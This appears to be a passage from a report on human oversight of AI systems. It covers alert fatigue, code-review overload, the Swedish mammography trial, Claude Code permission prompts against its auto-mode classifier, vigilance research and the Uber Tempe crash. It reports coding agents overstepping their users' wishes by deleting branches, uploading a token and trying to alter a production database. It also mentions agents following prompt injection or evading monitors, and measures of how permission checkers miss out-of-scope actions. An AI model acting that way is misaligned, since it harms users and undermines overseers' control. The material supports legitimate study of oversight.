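Reducing the number of alerts can also remove information that reviewers need. The supercomputing centre's software combined many scanning alerts into one summary and dropped the list of targeted machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts and had to recover other targets from much larger connection logs. An analyst who needs the same information would lose some of the time saved by the shorter queue.

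Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the ranked queue. They scored alerts on five signs of an attack, such as a rarely triggered rule firing or several different rules firing on one machine within a short time. Analysts would then review from the top until their time ran out. The researchers measured ranking quality by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Across eight datasets, the average AUROC was 0.92 for the combined score and 0.72 for ranking by the severity level that the rule's writer had assigned.

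In setting B's queue, 0.92 means that an average of 8% of the false alarms, about 240, come before a true alert. At seven minutes each, ten reviewers could clear them in half a day. At 0.72, about 840 would come first, more than the team could clear in a day. These are averages, and reviewers would still not reach a few harmful cases with very low scores. Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes the same time, because they know of no accepted way to predict how long one will take. They also measured the ranking without any analysts using it.

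*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested 52 volunteers from a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office. They used a guide to judge whether logins from two distant cities were suspicious. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The median participant caught about 85% of the true alarms in both groups. The median share of escalated alarms that were true was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second.

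Most of that fall seems to come from the larger share of false alarms. Participants in both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly, and the same error rate produces more mistaken escalations when there are more false alarms to judge. Participants were slower in the group with more false alarms, taking 21.4 seconds per alarm compared with 15.6 in the other group. A noisy monitor may therefore take up more staff time both by raising more alerts and by making each one slower to judge. The experiment had no deadline, lasted under an hour, and didn't test the 97% or 99% shares of false alarms that settings A and B produce. It does suggest that people can judge alerts this simple in seconds, in which case the sensitive setting could suit even a small team. Reviewing an agent's session log with hundreds of steps is likely to take far longer.

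### When the work doubles and the reviewers don't

Oversight can also become overloaded when AI systems produce more, even if the threshold stays the same. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they expect when many agents interact. A software company has already documented something similar in detail in code review, where one developer checks another's proposed change (a pull request) before it enters the product.

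*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

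| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with written comments fell from 39% to 21%, but total volume grew 3.1-fold, so the number with comments still rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved the extra work without it.

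Waiting times followed the same pattern. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review initially took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because it sent fewer changes through careful human review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically.

He and colleagues found no sign that the thinner review did harm, either in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which fell slightly, or in follow-up bug fixes. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same defects. But reversals and bug fixes don't capture slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, or security holes that nobody has found yet. The study supports the claim that review capacity limits careful review,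 but it does not show how much careful review the company needed.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

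He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The company they studied set its output target first and changed its review process under pressure from the review queue. This is the opposite of joint optimization, though nobody has measured what planning both together would have gained. Some reviewers now do their own triage. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a developer survey in which 13% used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention.

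### Routing cases to people with limited time

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies when a system should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a person. Early work assumed that a person was always available. Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, account for reviewers' limited time by dividing cases into batches, such as one working day's cases, and capping the number each reviewer can take from each batch. The period a batch covers matters because a reviewer who can handle 600 cases a month cannot handle 300 in one day.

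*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the case where nobody knows beforehand which reviewers are good at which tasks. Its method learns this from results as they come in, while keeping assignments within each reviewer's long-run capacity.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) comes closest to a threshold that depends on staffing. In its model, the penalty for sending a case to an expert depends on the current state of the queue. Sending a doubtful case does little harm when the experts are idle, but it delays every case behind it when they are busy. The right threshold may therefore change during the day. The system also learns only from the cases it sends, because nobody labels the others. An oversight team using this method would need to send a few low-scoring sessions for review as well, or it might never discover a kind of harm that the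 monitor scores too low.

This research supports one half of joint optimization, adapting the tool to the staff. It takes the staff as given, so a manager can't use it to decide whether to hire. It may also treat human accuracy as more stable than it is. Alves and colleagues assign cases using error rates estimated in advance, and estimates made when reviewers had seven minutes per case will be too optimistic when they have one minute.

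### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers than a single reading but is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. MASAI, a large randomized trial in Sweden, changed software and staffing together to test whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists viewed after reading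 the scan without the marks. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

Sixteen radiologists read the scans, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. Lång and colleagues let them see the risk scores from the start because they expected the radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and miss fewer cancers in scans they knew were high-risk.

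The trial's results came out in stages. After about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues checked that detection had not fallen below a safety limit of 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that screening had missed.

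| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The trial did not record reading time, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the interim figures that, at 50 scans an hour, the reduction in readings would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

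Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because finding more cancers isn't a benefit in itself if some would never have caused harm. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, the margin its designers had set beforehand, but not that it was better. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The rest of the 76 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, or ones that never needed treatment. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

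Researchers could count the cancers the trial missed because patients eventually fell ill and a registry recorded them. AI oversight teams rarely have a similar record of what they missed, and the agents they monitor might learn to avoid detection.

The interim results show why moving the second reader did so little harm. Radiologists found one cancer in every 14 scans with a score of 10, but only one in about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7. Those low-scoring scans made up about three quarters of the total, so ordinary double reading spends about three quarters of the second reader's work on them, much like setting B's even division of minutes. The radiologists also judged the software's flags for themselves, calling back only 39% of the women in its highest risk group.

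However, the trial can't show which change produced the benefit. In the notation used for complementarity, it measured V(old, old), with two readers and no AI, and V(new, new), with AI and one reader for most scans. It did not measure AI with two readers for every scan, or single reading without AI. Introducing AI also added triage, visible scores and marks at the same time.

Other studies give a rough idea of the missing values. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so dropping the second reader without adding AI would probably mean missing some cancers. In a Spanish study discussed by Hernström and colleagues, two radiologists read every scan with AI support and detected 8.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 in earlier patients. Hernström and colleagues describe this increase as similar to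 their own for women of the same age, but the Spanish programme called more women back and did not reduce the number of readings.

If these comparisons hold, the software helps under either staffing arrangement, so the decision to adopt it would not depend on staffing. The choice of staffing would still depend on the software, because single reading would be a good idea only with it. The evidence comes from different countries and patients, so it is only suggestive. How radiologists use the software may also matter. Two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI to the reading process in different ways and found only 4–5% more cancers, though different software could also explain the smaller increase.

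The score at which a scan gets a second reader is the trial's closest equivalent to an alert threshold, but the trial didn't vary it. The interim figures suggest that also giving a second reader to scans scored 8 or 9 would have added roughly 6,350 readings to the 46,345 in the AI group. Single readers had found 30 cancers in the scans with those scores. Whether the extra readings are worthwhile might depend on how many radiologists a programme has to spare.

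A cut-off may also need to be changed after it is chosen. The software's makers had calibrated it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% received one in the trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that when 12 British sites ran Google's mammography system alongside their normal work, the scans differed enough from earlier data that the threshold had to be reset. In a programme the size of the trial's AI group, each additional percentage point of scans above the cut-off adds about 530 second readings, so resetting the threshold also changes the radiologists' workload.

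## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Reviewers with an alert queue often learn of an action after it has happened. A coding agent's permission prompt appears before the action, so a user who recognized every harmful action could prevent them all. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic check would replace most of these prompts by default in its coding agent, Claude Code, and published data on how well people had answered them.

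### How permission prompts work

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old experiment files. Claude Code reads the project, which requires no permission, and then proposes a command that would delete a folder. In Manual mode, it pauses and shows the user the command. The user can approve it, refuse it, or tell Claude Code to stop asking about such commands. Users can also write allow-rules in a settings file so that matching commands run without a prompt.

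Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents that show why caution was warranted: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change a production database (one that a live service depends on). In each case the agent was overeager and did more than its user wanted. Agents can also make honest mistakes about what a command will affect, obey malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue goals of their own. In all four cases, the user can prevent the harm by refusing the action, without having to work out the cause.

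Nearly every risky action triggers an approval prompt, and a refusal always comes in time, whereas an alert queue can miss such an action or be reviewed too late to stop it. Success with prompts therefore depends almost entirely on whether the user recognizes the harmful action among the dozens or hundreds that Anthropic says a developer may have to judge in a day.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that a person checks requests less carefully as they answer many similar ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

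Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that people read plans and form opinions about them. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, since they may reject plans for being clumsy or solving the wrong problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 203 developers surveyed, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a poor approach, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

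Many users have turned off approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Nearly half of active users had therefore removed most of the protection if those percentages are shares of all active users, or about a quarter if they are shares of users with rules. The practice was spreading by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had told the program to stop asking about shell commands or had used "bypass" mode, which skips nearly all prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

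Developers report similar behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 developers answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

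General carelessness doesn't seem to explain why developers approve actions without close review. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than the rest to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), and differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap.

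### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic used seeded cases to measure directly whether people recognize dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, the AI model that makes the decisions in auto mode.

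Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the testers and the classifier disagreed. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. If either could veto a command, together they would block 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person would block six more commands, about half a percentage point, but the person would have to answer every prompt. If the testers had been as good at spotting the classifier's 116 misses as they were at spotting dangerous commands overall, they would have caught about 16 of them rather than six, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

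This is the opposite of complementarity. Adding a person gains 13.6 points when there is no other check, but only 0.6 when the classifier is already there. An organization that faced only dangers of this kind could install the classifier, drop the prompts and lose almost nothing. (The calculation assumes that testers would behave the same way with a classifier behind them. They might pay even less attention.)

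Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% even early in their sessions, before they had much time to tire. Rarity may have contributed, since people often miss targets they seldom see.

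Anthropic looked for the same difference in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

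These percentages are much weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode. Some may switch to manual approval when they work on production systems, where mistakes can do more damage, so the percentages could differ even if both checks were equally good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag sessions in the two modes equally often.

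### How far a technical fix goes

The tester study supports the conclusion that, for clearly dangerous commands, a purely technical fix worked where human review had failed. But the classifier has more trouble when the danger depends on what the user meant to allow.

In auto mode, actions such as reading files or editing them within the project generally go ahead without review. The classifier checks most of the rest in up to two steps. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it checks the same material again with written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is about nine of only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic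 examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits weren't. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the harder workload.

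In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer versions of three products on the same tasks. The automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Stronger models didn't solve the problem. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut the misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because it refused to answer any of the second-step requests, and the program treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

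The problem was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old files but didn't say to remove only their own, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. When Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope in the request, the products' miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the products also blocked fewer authorized actions. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

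Yang and colleagues also varied what the checker could read, using the same procedure with all nine models. The percentages are the shares of out-of-scope actions that the checker approved.

| What the checker receives | Scope not stated | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus the results of earlier commands | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's current owner and status | 59% | 1% |

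More information removed most of the remaining misses when the user had stated the scope, but didn't reduce misses when the user hadn't. For commands that cancel a computing job by its number, stating the scope wasn't enough by itself, because a job number doesn't show whose job it is. The miss rate was 55% without the scope and 60% with it. With both the scope and the results of earlier commands, it was 4%.

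Here a tool and what people do complement each other, which bears on one of Anthropic's design choices. Its classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, partly because they may contain hostile instructions and partly because adding them, along with the agent's own messages, made the classifier worse in the company's tests. That choice makes sense if requests are vague, but including the results might be better if an organization trains its staff to state boundaries. The experiment doesn't quite establish that the better design depends on whether staff state boundaries. The extra information reduced wrongful blocks even without a stated scope, so an engineer might include it in either case, and Yang and colleagues did not test hostile text in the checker's inputs. Their scope statements also came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will leave things out.

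### A badly designed job

The testers may also have done poorly because reviewing permission prompts was a badly designed job. The prompts interrupt people who are trying to finish something else, and often give them little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a request to run a setup script, for example, permits whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of file edits give users the most information, while prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give them the least.

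Better information may not prevent the decline, though. People who review agents' code can read the whole change, yet *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that they approved a larger share of changes as they gained experience. For changes by GitHub's Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found no similar trend for human-written changes over the same months in overlapping repositories, so these projects weren't just becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was usually fine.

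The tester study can't show how much of the failure was due to the job, because it compared the old job only with the classifier, not with a job that had fewer or better-designed decisions. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and nothing they approved could hurt them or their employer. That may matter a lot, because 82.2% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment like the testers'. Some testers may have approved a command they would have refused at work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product while preparing to make it the default, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

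*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of everyday tasks, comes closest to supplying the missing group. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. In another, a model allowed the actions it judged safe and passed the rest to the person. The last group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

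| | Approves every action | Model passes on doubtful actions | Sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven excessive actions to people, so every failure in that group happened because a person approved the action. People approved 46% of those actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Cutting the number of prompts nearly in half did not make people more careful. Setting rules in advance did no better, because participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

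This suggests that fewer prompts may not be enough, but a better-designed job could still help. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Some of the excessive actions were also mild, such as adding $12 insurance that a traveller hadn't requested but might be happy to have. All three groups blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which may have helped, but the people and tasks also differed.

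### Plans, boundaries and escalated cases

Auto mode moved people's decisions to other points in the work. A user can approve a plan and let the agent carry it out in auto mode. Users can also set boundaries in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to publish any code, the classifier blocks attempts to do so until that user lifts the restriction. Such an instruction can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written deny-rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

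Administrators can set boundaries for everyone by listing the repositories, storage and internal services that the classifier should trust, and the actions it must never approve. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a general request to clean up a repository doesn't authorize overwriting its shared history, but a direct instruction to do that to a particular branch does. Maintaining these lists is a job in itself, and it needs someone who knows the organization's systems. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge is the most useful thing people can contribute to the check. However, people in Yan's study approved 46% of excessive actions, so they may not know where the boundary is, or may not mind if an agent crosses it.

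When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Neither limit is adjustable. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

This fallback has a person decide the cases where the two checks are most likely to disagree. In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. A user who answered fallback prompts the same way would undo about 85% of the classifier's correct blocks. Users may do better than this because the prompts are now rare and because, according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organization's systems, which the user may have. But nobody seems to have measured how people answer these prompts. An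 oversight team could find out by adding seeded cases to its own escalations.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode for such work and verifies each action by hand, and another at the self-driving company Nuro who checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so they don't show what most users do. The practice still makes sense, because someone who has just decided that a task is dangerous will probably read more carefully than someone answering the fiftieth routine prompt.

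A weakness of the recommendation is that manual mode switches the classifier off, so the person's review replaces the automatic check instead of adding to it. In the tester study, people alone blocked 143 dangerous commands, while people and the classifier together would have blocked 943. For production changes, an organization should want both a person and the classifier to approve.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent commentary on the August announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks on three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But attacks on the company's latest models in bypass mode had an average success rate of only 0.09%,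 so the tests show little about how much protection auto mode added. Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the task.

Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. These limits don't depend on a user's attention or a classifier's accuracy when the agent acts, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure a sandbox (an isolated space for running commands) for each new capability, and that any task needing network access breaks the isolation.

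## Why people stop checking reliable systems, alone and in groups

Many overseers have a duller job than answering permission prompts. They watch a system that almost always works and act only if it fails, which may not happen for months. Psychologists have found three separate reasons why people miss these failures: their attention falls during a long watch, they overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and they check a machine less once it has proved reliable.

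### Long watches and rare targets

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch for long periods in the 1940s because airborne radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour watch. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline disappeared.

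People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even in a short session. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that roughly imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Players of a baggage-screening game missed most of the rarest illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. This matters for AI oversight because harmful actions come in many kinds, so a particular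 kind may turn up only once a year even if 3% of a team's alerts are real.

A general loss of alertness doesn't explain why people miss rare targets more often. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two targets in the same session and missed the rarer one more often, whereas a loss of alertness should have affected both. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three other possible causes. Searchers may give up sooner, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or look first at items that resemble the targets they usually find.

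### Complacency and the Uber crash

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. It differs from automation bias in that a complacent overseer may never look at the output.

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simple flight simulation while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the engine display caught nearly all the failures, so competing tasks seem to be part of the problem.

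On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

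| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane, plans to steer around it | Looking down |
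| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show since before the car reached the public road, and she had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash.

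Some of the faults were technical. Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating the woman as a new, stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. These faults probably mattered more than the one-second hold on braking. By a rough calculation, braking 1.2 seconds before impact within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph, because one limit made the braking force build up slowly.

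Uber also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

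Other faults were organizational. Uber banned operators from using phones and could dismiss them for it. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, usually after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The division had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations did that job too.

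The most instructive faults came from the combination of the software's design and Uber's reliance on the operator. Uber delayed emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and it counted on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The worry was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say how often needless braking was the cause. The delay might have been sensible with an attentive operator, but this operator was distracted, so it removed a second of braking from a car that nobody was watching. The software also didn't sound an alarm when the delay began.

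Meanwhile, Uber relied more heavily on the operator. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the spare staff to run more cars. This left no second person in the car to spot a hazard or notice if the operator was watching television.

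Uber also trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, a hazard that its engineers had left out of the software's predictions. The operators practised on motorized dummies that behaved like jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

Either working factory brakes or an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, so these safeguards were substitutes rather than complements. Substitutes should still be designed together, because how much a company needs reliable emergency braking depends on how well its operators watch. At Uber, each side weakened its own safeguard while counting on the other.

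The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It cited research showing that people detect fewer failures when a system rarely fails, and it ruled out fatigue. A long stretch at the wheel doesn't explain the crash either, because the operator in Tempe had been on the public road for only 39 minutes. The operator's longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came about 23 minutes before the crash. Uber later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. This may help with tired drivers, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the distraction in Tempe.

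When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed both how it supervised drivers and how the cars operated. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor. It also kept Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay, and made the software keep track of where an object had been. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the delay might still have had some use at 45 mph.

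The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a formal process for identifying and controlling risks. It recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require safety assessments from companies that test self-driving cars and check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before issuing a permit.

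### Paying people to keep checking

Uber could have checked whether its operators were watching, but many employers can't see how carefully someone reads an AI system's output, so they can reward only the result. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that rewarding results becomes more expensive as the system improves, and called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses a simple model to prove a more general version of their result.

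Suppose an AI system labels documents and an employee can either check each label or submit it unread. The system is wrong with probability p. An employee who puts in effort e notices an error with probability q(e), so the submitted label is wrong only if the system errs and the employee misses it:

chance of a wrong result = p × (1 − q(e))

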